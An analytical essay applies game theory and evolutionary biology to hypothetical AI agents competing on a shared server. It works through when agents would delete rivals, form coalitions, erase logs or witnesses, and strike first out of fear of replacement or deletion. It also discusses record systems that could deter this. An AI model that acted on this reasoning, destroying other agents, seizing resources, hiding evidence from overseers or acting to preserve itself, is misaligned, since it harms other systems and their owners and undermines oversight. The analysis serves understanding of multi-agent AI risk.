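Suppose one agent holds half of the processor time and two others hold a quarter each. The richest agent could rob one of the others if the third stood by, but the richest would then be strong enough to rob the third as well. The third agent can foresee this, so it sides with the victim. Together they have as much as the attacker, and the robbery fails. The third agent helps to protect its own share, without any duty to help or agreement with the victim.

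Jordan describes the balance of power as a stable set of wealth distributions. No single robbery can turn one distribution in the set into another, but any distribution outside the set can be turned into one inside it by a single robbery. He proved that such a set contains only finitely many distributions. When an agent's power is its wealth, each agent in these distributions holds either nothing or a share of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Three agents with equal shares are therefore not safe, since two can rob the third and hold half each. The set includes that outcome and also the distribution in which one agent has everything. An agent with nothing has no power to contribute to anyone's defence. An AI agent that lost all its processor time would be disabled rather than destroyed if its owner could restart it, but it couldn't recover by its own efforts.

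A slight change can undo the balance. If the shares moved from 50, 25 and 25 to 52, 24 and 24, the richest agent could rob both of the others at once. In *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* (2009), where agents also produce wealth, the balance is typically too delicate to support every efficient distribution. In *Asymmetric majority pillage games* (2023), Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara let agents differ in how much they add to a coalition's power apart from their wealth, and find that with three agents there is sometimes no stable set.

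### Where the protection fails

An agent with more than half of the total power can eliminate the others without allies. In the first example, agent 5 could do this if its owner upgraded it to a power of 8. If agents 3 and 4 know that the upgrade is coming, agent 3 no longer has a reason to refuse to join an attack on agent 5. Agent 4 may attack agent 3 afterwards, but agent 3 also faces elimination if it lets the upgrade happen. Powell found the same pressure to attack before power shifts between two states.

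A smaller upgrade could end the peace. If agent 3's power rose to 4, the two agents with power 4 could eliminate agent 5, and then neither could eliminate the other. Each one's share would rise from about 31% to 50%. Exactly equal power is unusual among states but could be common among agents that run the same model.

Binding promises, which would solve the two-agent problem, can remove the protection when there are three. If agent 4 could commit itself never to attack agent 3, the two would eliminate agent 5, and agent 3's share would rise from 25% to 43%. Wagner likewise found that making it easier for states to form binding agreements may make a system less stable. Agents may not need a binding agreement. In Fan's 2019 extension of the coalition model, which Polborn and Polborn mention, agents can destroy some of their own power to make an alliance credible. By cutting its power from 4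 to 3, agent 4 would become agent 3's equal, and together they would still outweigh agent 5. Once they eliminated agent 5, agent 4's share of the server would rise from a third to a half.

In the coalition model, the more powerful side always wins. Polborn and Polborn drop that assumption. In their model, attackers with combined power a beat defenders with combined power d with probability

a^α / (a^α + d^α).

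If α is very large, the stronger side almost always wins, as in the original model. If α is 1, the chance of winning is proportional to power. An attacker may fight one opponent while the third agent stays out or joins in. Each agent compares its chance of ending up with everything to the share it has in peace.

The trio with powers 3, 4 and 5 is no longer safe when α is 2. Agents 4 and 5 can attack agent 3 together and win nine times in ten. Agent 4 knows that agent 5 will then attack it and will probably win. Still, joining the attack gives agent 4 about a 35% chance of being the last survivor, slightly more than its 33% share in peace. Agent 5 gains more, with a 55% chance compared to a 42% share.

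Raising α to 4 makes betrayal more dangerous for the weaker partner and rules out that coalition, but agent 4 now attacks agent 5 without asking for help. Agent 3 would have preferred peace, which gave it 25%, and it refused to plan an attack with agent 4. Once the fight has begun, though, it has about a 15% chance of being the last survivor if it stays out and 19% if it joins agent 4. So it joins, which raises agent 4's chance to about 60%.

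Polborn and Polborn find that no trio is stable if α is below 1, and practically none if it is above 20. Between those values, at most a small range of power distributions is stable, and the range changes with α. Trios of nearly equal agents collapse at every finite value of α, because any two agents have a good enough chance of surviving the second fight to make the first worthwhile. One of their historical examples is the Soviet leadership after Lenin's death. Stalin allied with Zinoviev and Kamenev against Trotsky, then with Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky against Zinoviev and Kamenev, and finally turned on his later allies.

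Making fights more damaging does not reliably protect agents either. The prospect of heavy losses can discourage an attack when there are two agents, but with three it may also reassure the weaker member of a coalition that its partner won't turn on it later. If agents 3 and 4 would both lose too much by fighting each other, they can eliminate agent 5 and then live in peace.

Bargaining may also be harder with three parties. Powell starts from the premise that some agreement is always better for both sides than fighting. In *More Dangerous Than Dyads*, Gallop (2016) shows that this premise depends on there being exactly two sides. In his three-player game, war can be an equilibrium even if no player has hidden information or trouble keeping promises.

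All this protection also assumes that agents care about their own survival or their own share, and gain nothing from a rival's loss itself. In *The Attrition Dynamics of Multilateral War* (2018), each side instead tries to maximise its own surviving force minus that of its enemies. In that model, everyone is annihilated unless one side is strong enough to destroy all the others combined.

### Annihilation without choice

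*On War*, by Ispolatov, Krapivsky and Redner, presents a model from physics in which agents make no choices. Its "civilizations" are growing domains that fight whenever they touch. The smaller domain always disappears, and the larger one shrinks by ε times the smaller one's size. The factor ε runs from 0, when the winner loses nothing, to 1, when its losses equal the loser's. A domain of size 30 that meets one of size 10 ends up at 20 if ε is 1, and at 28 if ε is 0.2.

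If no new domains arrive, the number of domains falls roughly in inverse proportion to time, and the survivors keep growing. If small domains keep appearing, the outcome depends on whether ε is above or below 1/2. Domain edges all advance at the same constant speed, so by the time a new domain reaches size i, the nearest edge of its larger neighbour has moved forward by i/2. If the neighbour then defeats the new domain, that edge is pushed back by εi. If ε is above 1/2, the edge ends up behind where it stood when the new domain appeared. This leaves room for newcomers, and the system settles into a steady state with many domains of similar size. If ε is below 1/2, the winner keeps some of the ground it gained, and a few superpowers come to dominate.

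So a population can stay diverse even though every encounter ends in destruction. If several AI agents were always running on a server, they might still be deleting each other, with new arrivals replacing the deleted ones. To tell whether the agents were showing restraint, observers would have to check whether the same agents survived and whether stronger ones had passed up chances to delete them.

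Applying the physicists' rule to the trio with powers 3, 4 and 5 shows how much its safety depended on foresight. In this example, power is size, ε is 1 and agents don't grow between fights. If the two strongest meet first, agent 5 annihilates agent 4 but shrinks to size 1. Agent 3 then annihilates agent 5 and survives with size 2. The weakest agent wins, as it often does in a truel, but here only because the two strongest happened to meet first.

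## Reputation when the victim cannot testify

Reputation can protect an agent even when nobody else is in danger, whereas in a balance of power an agent defends its neighbour because it would be the next victim. If A deletes B, C and D may stop dealing with A, and A may spare B because it expects this. This is indirect reciprocity, in which third parties treat an agent well or badly according to how it has treated others.

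*Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 2005) describes models in which no two players meet more than once. A victim can never punish the player that cheated it, even if it survives, so other players have to. The models seem well suited to destruction because they don't rely on the victim to retaliate, but the other players still have to find out what happened, and a deleted agent cannot tell them.

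### How likely others must be to know

In the standard model, chance picks two players in each round. One of them, the donor, can pay a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. On the server, a donor might lend processor time that costs it 1 and is worth 5 to the recipient. Suppose that agents help everyone except those they know to have refused help before. An agent that refuses saves 1 now. If the next possible donor knows about the refusal, the agent loses 5. With a probability q that the donor knows, the expected loss is 5q, so helping is worthwhile only if q is greater than 1/5. The general condition is

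q > c/b,

which Nowak and Sigmund first derived in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (1998).

Similar arithmetic applies to deletion if c is what an agent gives up by leaving a rival alone and b is what others would withhold from it afterwards. If A would gain 10 by deleting B, but C and D would withhold help worth 40 if they found out, A refrains only if the chance of their finding out is greater than one in four.

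### Punishing without becoming an offender

The simplest reputation rule rates an agent good if it helped last time and bad if it refused. Under this rule, nobody has a reason to punish. If C refuses to help A, which has a bad record, C saves 1 but gets a bad record itself and may lose 5 when it next needs help. C does better by helping A, and so does everyone else. Even if agents punish anyway, agents that help everyone can gradually spread unnoticed, as they can with trigger strategies.

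The remedy is to judge a refusal to help by who was refused. In 2004 Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa examined all 4,096 combinations of 256 rules for judging donors and 16 rules for acting on the judgements. Only eight combinations, now called the leading eight, sustained cooperation and were evolutionarily stable. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) sets out what the eight have in common.

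| Donor's record | Recipient's record | Donor's action | Record after helping | Record after refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Helps | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Refuses | Varies | Good |
| Bad | Good | Helps | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Bad | Varies | Varies | Varies |

The second row solves the punisher's problem, because a good agent that refuses to help an offender stays good. The third row lets an offender regain a good reputation by helping a good agent. Three judgements can each be good or bad depending on the rule, which gives the eight combinations.

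When errors are very rare, these rules work whenever b is greater than c. Errors raise the requirement. For two of the eight, Glynatsi and colleagues find that cooperation is stable if

b/c > 1/[(1 − 2μ)(1 − μₑ)(1 − ε)],

where μ is the chance of recording the wrong judgement, μₑ the chance that a donor fails to help when it means to, and ε the chance that observers mistake a refusal for help. If each is 10%, b must be at least 1.54 times c. The last kind of error resembles a concealed attack. If observers miss four offences in five and make no other mistakes, b must exceed 5c, which is the same threshold as in the earlier example with q at 1/5.

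The leading eight let an agent clear a bad record quickly, which suits a refusal to help better than a deletion. When errors are rare, an agent with a bad record loses only b, the value of one favour, because its next good deed clears the record. An agent that gained 10 from a deletion would still come out ahead after losing a favour worth 5. Glynatsi and colleagues also analyse slower forgiveness. If a good deed clears a bad record only with probability r, a good record is worth b/r. With b at 5 and r at 0.1, that is 50, more than enough to deter the deletion. But r cannot be zero in their model, because mistakes would then accumulate until everyone had a bad record.

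Agents could also give up some of their own payoff to harm an offender, instead of just refusing to help it. This makes a bad record worse for the offender, but an agent will punish this way only if it would lose standing by merely refusing. In *Indirect reciprocity provides a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment*, Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2009) find that such punishment is efficient only in a narrow range of cases.

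### Enforcement in large groups

Economists have studied how much cooperation groups can sustain without any records. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) surveys this work, beginning with a scheme that Michihiro Kandori analysed in 1992. Players meet at random and do not recognise each other. Each cooperates until a partner defects, and from then on defects against everyone. The first victim defects against its next partner, that partner defects against others, and defection eventually spreads back to the original offender. If players are patient enough for the size of their group, fear of starting this contagion keeps them cooperating. Because contagion spreads exponentially at first, even a large group does not need extraordinary patience.

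Contagious punishment normally starts when a victim turns on its next partner. A deleted victim has no next partner, so if only the victim saw the attack, the punishment never starts. If a bystander does start it, agents all begin deleting one another, including those that did nothing wrong.

Contagion is fragile even when victims survive. Wolitzky reports a 2020 result, obtained with Takuo Sugaya, that if each player has a small, fixed chance of being the kind that always defects, the average payoff in a large enough anonymous group falls almost to that of constant mutual defection, however patient the players are. One more defector hardly changes what the rest experience, so a rational player can behave like one without being noticed. It would be rash to assume that a group of AI agents from many owners contains none that always defect.

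Large groups therefore need records, and it matters what the records contain. Suppose a record lists only an agent's own past actions. In the one-day game between A and B, attacking a peaceful partner gains an agent 2 (5 instead of 3), and attacking an attacker gains it 1 (1 instead of 0). To deter agents from attacking peaceful partners, a recorded attack must reduce their later payoffs by more than 2. For agents to be willing to punish an attacker by attacking it, a recorded attack must reduce their later payoffs by less than 1. Both conditions can't hold, because the record doesn't show whom the agent attacked. Satoru Takahashi showed in 2010 that, with payoffs like these, the only strict equilibrium (one in which every agent would lose by deviating) is constant attack. If agents gained more from attacking an attacker than from attacking a peaceful partner, cooperation could last, though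 in Takahashi's version errors would gradually erode it.

Records that also show how each partner behaved can support cooperation when players live long and errors are rare, as Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021) prove in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*. These records don't need to include the history of a partner's partners, or of their partners in turn.

They also identify a case in which records of an agent's own actions are enough. It requires a punishment that hurts the offender but that nobody would want to use on a cooperative partner. Refusing to trade meets this condition because an agent that refuses a willing partner loses the trade too, whereas attacking a peaceful agent benefits the attacker. When agents punish by refusing to trade, the record can leave out refusals and list only attacks. Nobody destroys anyone in this model, but its logic is encouraging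 for a non-destruction norm. If agents punish deletion only by refusing to deal with the offender, observers need to know only who has deleted somebody. The exception is an agent that deleted an attacker in self-defence, since its record would look the same as that of an agent that deleted without provocation.

### When the attack removes the evidence

Reputation records usually depend on reports from survivors. On eBay, a cheated buyer leaves a bad rating. If agent A deletes agent B, a record that shows B's behaviour as well as A's needs to include what B did before the deletion. But A may be the only one left who knows, and it can say that B attacked first.

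Bystanders can report a deletion in the victim's place if there are enough of them. If each independently has a 10% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one notices is 19% with two bystanders and 65% with ten. A witness must then be willing to report it. Wolitzky cites evidence that eBay sellers in 2006 and 2007 gave bad ratings to buyers who had rated them badly, in retaliation. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from rating buyers, probably for that reason. A witness to a deletion risks worse retaliation, because the attacker could delete it too.

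Witnesses also give an attacker a reason to delete them. Suppose each of the four agents on the server gets 1 a day from trading with each of the others, and taking over a deleted agent's processor time is worth 1.5 a day. If A deletes only B, it gains 1.5 and loses 1 in trade with B. If C and D find out and refuse to deal with A, it loses another 2. Reputation deters this attack if they have more than a 25% chance of finding out, so the two bystanders' combined 19% chance is slightly too low. But if A can delete all three at once, it gains 4.5 a day and loses only 3 in trade, and no agent is left to punish it. Certain detection would therefore deter A from deleting B alone, but not from deleting all three.

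Pei (2024), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, models players who can erase evidence. One motivating example is restaurants that bribe customers to delete bad reviews. Players from two large populations meet at random. After each encounter, a player sees the entry its action generated and decides whether to keep or erase it. Its next partner sees the entries it kept, but not how many encounters it has had or when they happened.

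Pei finds that when players can erase entries from their records, those with sufficiently long expected lifespans almost never cooperate, however patient they are. Longer lives usually make cooperation easier, because players have more to lose. But a player who can erase today's entry can always keep its current standing, so its prospects never get worse. It cooperates only if a good new entry will improve its prospects enough to outweigh what it gives up by cooperating. Its prospects can improve only so far, so it can be rewarded this way only a limited number of times. A long-lived player reaches that limit early and then spends most of its life defecting.

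Pei proves an upper bound on how often players cooperate. With the payoffs from the one-day game, and agents that value tomorrow at 0.9 of today if they survive, the bound is 41% for an expected lifespan of 100 days, 4.5% for 1,000 days and 0.45% for 10,000 days. Very short-lived players do not cooperate either, because they have too little future to care about. At intermediate lifespans, some cooperation is possible if a player gives up less by cooperating with a defector than with a cooperator. The one-day game meets this condition, since a player gives up 1 by cooperating with a defector and 2 by cooperating with a cooperator. If players instead give up more by cooperating with a defector, Pei finds no cooperation in any equilibrium that is robust to small private differences in payoffs.

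Even the successful case is not very reassuring. In the equilibrium that Pei constructs, players start as juniors and become seniors after cooperating once. Juniors always cooperate with seniors and sometimes with each other, while seniors defect against everyone. If players live too long, there are so many seniors that it is no longer worth cooperating to become one. Under such a norm among AI agents, newcomers would show restraint towards established agents even as those agents attacked them.

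Pei's players survive defection, so the model does not describe destruction directly. But deleting the only witness also erases the record of the deletion. An AI agent's lifespan, in the model's sense, might also be shorter than the time it runs. Pei notes that the results are the same if players never leave but have their whole records wiped at random intervals. The result about long lives also depends on partners not knowing how many encounters an agent has had. If encounters were numbered, agents could notice a missing entry and treat it as a bad sign.

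### Observers who disagree

The leading eight assume that everyone agrees on who is good. In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) let each player form its own opinions. They simulated populations of 50 in which bystanders saw 90% of interactions and observers misread 5% of what they saw, with b at 5 and c at 1. Each of the eight rules competed against players that always helped and players that never did, and players tended to copy whoever was doing better.

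Four of the rules accounted for less than 1% of the population over time. A fifth rule survived but judged everyone bad, so its followers helped nobody. Two more were present less than a third of the time. Only the consistent standing rule did well, at 89%. But when Hilbe and colleagues varied the conditions, the average cooperation rate rarely exceeded 65%.

A single mistaken judgement can spread. Suppose C wrongly believes that D is bad and refuses to help it. Everyone who thinks D is good then marks C as bad for refusing. Those who still think C is good will disagree with them about whether the next agent to refuse C is bad. Some rules for assigning reputations always recover from a single disagreement, but so slowly that new errors can occur first.

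The four rules that nearly vanished also let a bad player earn a good record by refusing to help another bad player. In a population with equal numbers of rule-followers, constant helpers and constant defectors, followers of these rules considered between 31% and 50% of the defectors good. If a non-destruction norm worked this way, an agent that had deleted another could regain a good record by deleting another agent that had done the same.

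Disagreement is more dangerous when agents punish offenders by destroying them. An agent that loses trade because of a false accusation can recover once opinions change, but a deleted agent cannot. This is a second reason to prefer refusing to deal with offenders, which also requires simpler records.

Researchers have since proposed ways to fix this. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, rate individuals on a finer scale than good or bad. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* also treats reputation as continuous, and finds that when observers miss some interactions, the main effect is on how quickly a population settles after a disagreement. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, in *Indirect reciprocity with simple records*, avoid the problem by basing each individual's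 record on their own behaviour. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, still regarded the stability of cooperation under private judgement as an open question, and developed a new method for analysing it.

Hilbe and colleagues suggest that norms that fail when agents judge privately may work when agents share and discuss what they saw. AI agents could do this easily by consulting one shared record. But *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* likens public reputation to a central authority that watches everyone and assigns the labels. Agents that rely on such a record still punish others themselves, but on the basis of judgements they did not make.

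### New names for old offenders

An offender can also abandon its record. In 2001 Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied players who could leave a platform and return under a new name. An established player can always become a newcomer this way, so it can never be worse off than one, and the only way to punish it is to treat newcomers badly.

Friedman and Resnick called this paying dues. Newcomers always cooperate, while established players sometimes defect against them. If an established agent on the server earned 3 a day and a newcomer only 1, an offender would lose 10 over five days as a newcomer, about enough to cancel a one-time gain of 10 from a deletion. But if the deletion brought in an extra 1.5 a day indefinitely, no fixed period of dues would deter a patient agent.

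Honest newcomers also have to accept worse treatment at first. Wolitzky notes that when players sometimes make mistakes and can easily take new names, there is a limit to what the group can achieve, however patient its members are. On a server where owners keep replacing their agents, much of the population might be treated as newcomers at any time. The treatment would also have to be milder than destruction. Established agents could, for example, withhold processor time from a newcomer or refuse it administrator rights for the first few weeks.

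### What a record system would need

Witnesses have to survive the attack. Any agent with administrator rights on the server could delete a log stored there, so at least one copy would have to be out of its reach. The log would need to number every encounter and note when an agent stopped responding, so that others would notice a deletion that nobody saw. The log need not include a way to punish anyone, but somebody has to protect it. The agents could enforce the norm by themselves only as long as that protection lasted.

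Reputation also requires identities that last. The obvious choice is to attach the record to the owner's account, which is harder to replace than an agent. A new agent would then inherit the record of the one it replaced. That seems fair if the owner ordered the deletion, but less fair if the old model caused it and the owner has since switched to a better one.

The hardest requirement is telling defence from aggression. A log could record which agent sent the first deletion command, which would prevent the survivor from inventing an attack, but it could not establish whether an agent that struck first had good reason to expect one. Other agents could excuse first strikes made out of fear, but then any attacker could claim to have been afraid. If they instead treat every first strike as aggression, an agent that expects to be deleted will probably strike anyway, since a bad record is better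 than deletion. Reputation is therefore better at deterring attacks made for gain than attacks made out of fear.

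## Evolutionary models of fighting: when killing rivals is selected for

Reputation requires agents to remember what others did and to act on it. Animals often have much less information about each other, yet fights within a species seldom end in death. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and male mule deer stop attacking when an opponent turns away and exposes its side. An animal that killed its rivals could win more mates and leave more offspring than its restrained neighbours, so killing ought to spread even if the species suffered. The once accepted explanation, that restraint protects the species, doesn't account for this. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, therefore looked for a reason restraint would benefit the individual.

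In the simulated contests, two equally strong animals took turns choosing whether to use a harmless tactic, use a dangerous one or retreat. Each dangerous move had a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent, which then had to give up. An animal gained 60 points for winning, lost 100 points for being seriously injured and got a small bonus if the contest ended quickly.

A "Hawk", which always used dangerous tactics, had an average payoff of 80 against a "Mouse", which fled from the first dangerous move. But Hawks averaged −19.5 against each other, while a Mouse averaged 19.5 against a Hawk because it escaped unhurt and saved time. Mice could therefore invade a population of Hawks. The most successful strategy was "Retaliator", which used harmless tactics until its opponent turned dangerous and then fought back. Retaliators averaged 29 against each other, and Hawks averaged −18.1 against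 them.

Retaliator has the same weakness as the trigger strategy. A Mouse among Retaliators also averages 29, so Mice can spread by random drift. Once they exceed 7% of the population, an occasional unprovoked attack becomes advantageous. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, report that other researchers soon questioned the numbers behind Retaliator's success. They think the idea for Retaliator probably came from Cold War theories of deterrence, which Price knew well.

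The animals in this model don't remember earlier fights, so a victim can retaliate only within the same fight, and only if it survives the first blow. Maynard Smith and Price noted that if a dangerous move caused serious injury 90% of the time instead of 10%, striking first would be advantageous and Hawk would become evolutionarily stable. A command to delete another AI system probably disables its target at a rate closer to 90% than to 10%.

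### Hawks and Doves

A simpler game, Hawk–Dove, shows how the amount of fighting depends on the prize. It is often credited to the 1973 paper, but Leimar and McNamara point out that the paper did not actually study it. Two animals meet over a prize worth V. A Dove retreats from a Hawk but shares the prize with another Dove. Two Hawks fight until one is injured. Each is equally likely to win V or to suffer an injury that costs C, so each averages (V − C)/2. With a prize of 4 and an injury cost of 10, the payoffs to the animal on the left are:

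| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −3 | 4 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 2 |

If a share h of the population plays Hawk, a Hawk averages −3h + 4(1 − h) = 4 − 7h and a Dove averages 2(1 − h) = 2 − 2h. These payoffs are equal when h = 0.4. Hawks do better below that share and become more common, while Doves do better above it. The population therefore settles at 40% Hawk play, or V/C in general. At that point, two Hawks meet in 16% of encounters, and the average payoff is 1.2, compared with 2 if everyone played Dove.

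A larger prize brings more fighting. When the prize V is 8, 80% of play is Hawk. Once the prize exceeds the loss from injury, Hawk does better than Dove against either opponent. With V = 12, a Hawk averages 1 against a Hawk, while a Dove gets 0. Against a Dove, a Hawk gets 12, while another Dove averages 6. Everyone then plays Hawk and averages 1, although a population of Doves would average 6.

### What a dead fighter loses

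When losing a fight means death, the loser gives up everything it would have gained later if it had retreated. Let W be the value of that future and V the value of what the animals are fighting over. An animal that retreats keeps W. An animal that fights an equal has an even chance of getting V + W and an even chance of getting nothing, so it averages (V + W)/2. Fighting is better when V > W. This is the central idea of *The evolution of fatal fighting* (Enquist and Leimar, 1990), whose full model also lets the animals learn during the fight which of them is stronger and give up before either dies.

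Suppose two agents can fight over a prize worth 10, and each has an even chance of winning or being destroyed. An agent whose future is worth 30 should retreat, because fighting is worth 20 on average and retreating keeps the 30. If its owner plans to replace it soon, so that its future is worth 4, it should attack, because fighting is then worth 7.

Leimar and McNamara conclude that an animal's prospects beyond the fight determine when fighting turns lethal, rather than the threat of retaliation that the 1973 paper stressed. Evidence from nature fits this well. At most one of the queens that emerge in a honeybee colony can inherit it, and they fight to the death. Across fig wasp species, males injure each other more severely when fewer females emerge in each fig. Weapons show a similar pattern. In many species, horns and antlers have evolved from small, dangerous weapons into large ones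 suited to display and pushing, whereas honeybee stings and fig-wasp mandibles have become efficient at killing.

Whether rivals can leave also affects whether killing is selected for. *Lethal Fighting in Nematodes Is Dependent on Developmental Pathway* describes worms that develop and breed inside a dead insect, where the males coil around each other and often kill. The conditions it lists for fatal fighting include a valuable resource in one compact mass that the competitors cannot leave. An AI agent tied to one crowded server is in much the same position as the worms, while an agent that its owner can move to another server has a future elsewhere.

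In the two-agent server game, by contrast, more patient agents had more reason to attack, because a longer future also made the prize larger. A long future favours restraint only if an agent can get most of its benefits without winning the current fight.

### Deferring to the possessor

Animals can also avoid fights by following a convention about who gives way. In 1976 Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker analysed a strategy called Bourgeois, which plays Hawk if it already holds the resource and Dove if it arrives second. On the server, an agent following this rule would defend the processor time it was using but never take any from another agent.

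Suppose the prize is worth 4, an injury subtracts 10, and each animal is the possessor in half of its contests. Bourgeois animals never fight each other and average 2. A newcomer that always plays Hawk gets 4 as possessor but −3 as intruder, for an average of 0.5. One that always plays Dove gets 2 as possessor and 0 as intruder, for an average of 1, so neither can invade. But if the prize were worth 12, an intruder that fought would average 1 instead of 0, and respect for possession would break down. As in Hawk–Dove, peace requires the prize to be worth less than the harm from losing a fight.

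Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, pointed out that a convention of deferring to owners makes a territory worth more, because nobody will challenge its holder. The convention also gives an animal without a territory less to lose by dying, because if every territory has an owner, it will probably never breed. In the extreme case, it has nothing to lose and should fight even if it will probably be killed. Grafen called this the desperado effect. It arises when territories last a long time, animals cannot breed without one, and vacancies are rare.

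Other conventions have the same problem if they create permanent losers. If the larger animal always won, the smallest adult would have no reason to accept the rule. Priority for older animals avoids this problem, because a young animal that waits will eventually be old. Priority for the young would fail, because an old animal could never benefit from it again.

Suppose a server is full and owners delete any agent that can't get enough processor time to do its work. If established agents keep their shares indefinitely, a newcomer that respects those shares will be deleted anyway, so it may as well attack. Giving priority to the longest-running agents would be safer if newcomers could expect to run long enough to get priority themselves, but few could if owners replaced their agents every month.

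A "desperado", an animal that will die unless it fights and wins, may do best to fight even when the fight will probably kill both rivals. Cronin and Monnin (2010), in *Self-sacrifice in 'desperado' contests between relatives*, modelled two ant queens competing for a colony. Workers will kill the second-born queen unless she fights and wins, but a fight may kill both queens. If the queens are unrelated and equally strong, the second-born should fight however likely it is that both will die, as long as she has some chance of surviving. If they are full sisters, she should give way when the chance of both dying exceeds one in seven, because a surviving sister will pass on many of the same genes. Cronin and Monnin built the model to explain a species in which second-born queens usually give way. An AI agent would have a comparable reason for restraint only if it, or whatever selected its behaviour,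 valued its rival's survival.

*From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior* (Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell, 2006) found that the desperado effect can partly correct itself. In its model, the value of a territory and the fitness lost by fighting both depend on how much fighting there is. When many animals without territories die in fights, fewer remain to compete for each vacancy, so waiting becomes a better choice for the survivors.

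Kokko and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of death rates, danger in fights and speed of finding territories, each time starting from a population that always fought. Complete or partial respect for owners evolved in 592 cases, and constant fighting persisted in 398. In the other 10, the population evolved a paradoxical rule that owners always give way to intruders. In the simplest model, this rule is stable whenever the opposite rule, Bourgeois, is stable, but they knew of reports of it in only two species.

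Respect for owners was only partial in some of the 592 cases. In one, intruders still challenged owners in about 40% of encounters. Complete respect required fights to be risky and owners to die often from other causes, which creates vacancies. A population in which neither owners nor intruders were ever aggressive was never stable. The total depends on the ranges from which the modellers drew their parameter values, so it does not mean that respect evolves 59% of the time in nature.

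### Why small populations are more dangerous

Most of these models assume a population so large that one death has no noticeable effect on the average payoff. Among four agents on a server, one death can change it noticeably. Selection depends on relative success, so a behaviour can spread by lowering other agents' payoffs as well as by raising the payoffs of agents that have it. Biologists call behaviour spiteful when an individual lowers its own payoff to harm another.

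Suppose one of N agents pays a cost a to do h of harm to another. Its own payoff falls by a, and the average payoff of the other N − 1 agents falls by h/(N − 1). The spiteful agent comes out ahead of that average if

a < h/(N − 1).

With two agents, doing 10 of harm is worthwhile for a spiteful agent if it loses less than 10 itself. With 100 agents, it is worthwhile only if the agent loses less than about 0.1, because nearly all of its competitors are unaffected.

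Forber and Smead derived this condition in 2014 from a model that *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox* (Heydon, 2023) sets out and extends. In each meeting, an agent either gives its partner a benefit or accepts a small loss to withhold it. A larger benefit can help spite spread, because withholding it does more harm. Unlike an attacker in the earlier trade models, the spiteful agent still receives benefits from the agents it harms. Chance also matters more when benefits are large, because the small loss then makes little proportional difference to an agent's success.

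Heydon adds a loss when two spiteful agents meet, for example because they fight. This does not stop the first spiteful agent, which has no other spiteful agent to meet, but it limits how far spite can spread. In a population of 100, suppose that an agent that withholds a benefit loses 0.1, its partner loses 20, and the agent loses a further 1 if the partner is spiteful too. Selection then favours spite only while there are no more than 11 spiteful agents.

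Whether selection favors destroying rivals depends heavily on who gets what the victim had. Suppose a server has N places, and whenever an agent is deleted, the owners fill its place with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor. One agent has a tendency to attack, and each attempt has a probability q of destroying the attacker instead of its victim. After one attempt, the expected number of agents with this tendency is (1 − q)N/(N − 1). The tendency spreads on average only if this number is greater than 1, which requires q < 1/N. The risk to the attacker must therefore be below 50% in a population of two, and below 1% in a population of 100. The limit is lower in the larger population because the other 98 survivors, who took no risk, are each as likely as the attacker to be copied into the empty place.

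A large population would lose this protection if the empty place always went to a copy of the attacker. Selection would then favour attacks with a risk of up to 50%, whatever the population's size.

Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Evolutionary determinants of war*, apply selection for relative success to disputes between states. In their model, n countries are randomly paired, and each pair receives a fixed proposal for dividing a prize. If they fight over it instead, each country chooses how much to spend, and its chance of winning depends on its spending and strength. Two equally strong countries that cared only about their own payoffs would each spend a quarter of the prize. A fight would then be worth 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 of the prize to each, so they would accept any share of at least a quarter.

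Selection makes equally strong countries more demanding. They accept only a share of at least

(1/4) × n/(n − 1).

When two countries fight over a prize, evolutionarily stable behaviour makes each spend half the prize's value, so on average both end up with nothing. Suppose one of them is instead offered 40% of the prize. Accepting would leave it behind a rival with 60%, whereas fighting would on average leave both with nothing and neither behind, so it rejects the offer. If the countries differ in strength, the only division both accept is the one that exactly matches their chances of winning.

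| | 2 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cost below which 10 of harm to a rival pays | 10 | About 0.1 |
| Risk of death below which killing pays, if a random survivor fills the place | 50% | 1% |
| Smallest share that equally strong rivals accept instead of fighting | 50% | About 25.3% |

Konrad and Morath suggest that governments might come to behave this way by imitating the most successful governments, without any country dying out. Owners of AI agents could have the same effect by copying whichever agent scores highest. N is then the number of agents they compare. If a thousand servers each run four agents and owners compare only agents on the same server, N is effectively 4. *Spite and the scale of competition* (2004) reports a related effect in biology, where local competition can help spite spread among individuals that recognise their own kind by a shared marker. Owners who kept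 every agent that completed its tasks, whatever its rank, would give agents much less reason to sabotage each other.

### When selection favours restraint

In these models, selection favours restraint when agents can expect a long future whether or not they win the present fight, when fighting is dangerous for the attacker, and when each agent has many competitors that would share the gains from a rival's death. More lethal weapons favour restraint only if they make attacking riskier. The 1973 simulation showed that a weapon that kills the victim before it can respond has the opposite effect.

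Repeated meetings can also help, because rivals learn which of them would win. Male red deer roar at each other, then walk in parallel, and only then lock antlers. Leimar and McNamara explain that the more demanding stages generally occur in longer contests between rivals of similar strength. In social groups, animals may fight while they establish a hierarchy and later settle disputes without fighting. This requires that animals can survive the early contests and that losers still have something to gain by surviving. It might work less well for AI agents if the ability to delete a rival depends mainly on acting first, since a harmless trial of strength would then reveal little about who would win.

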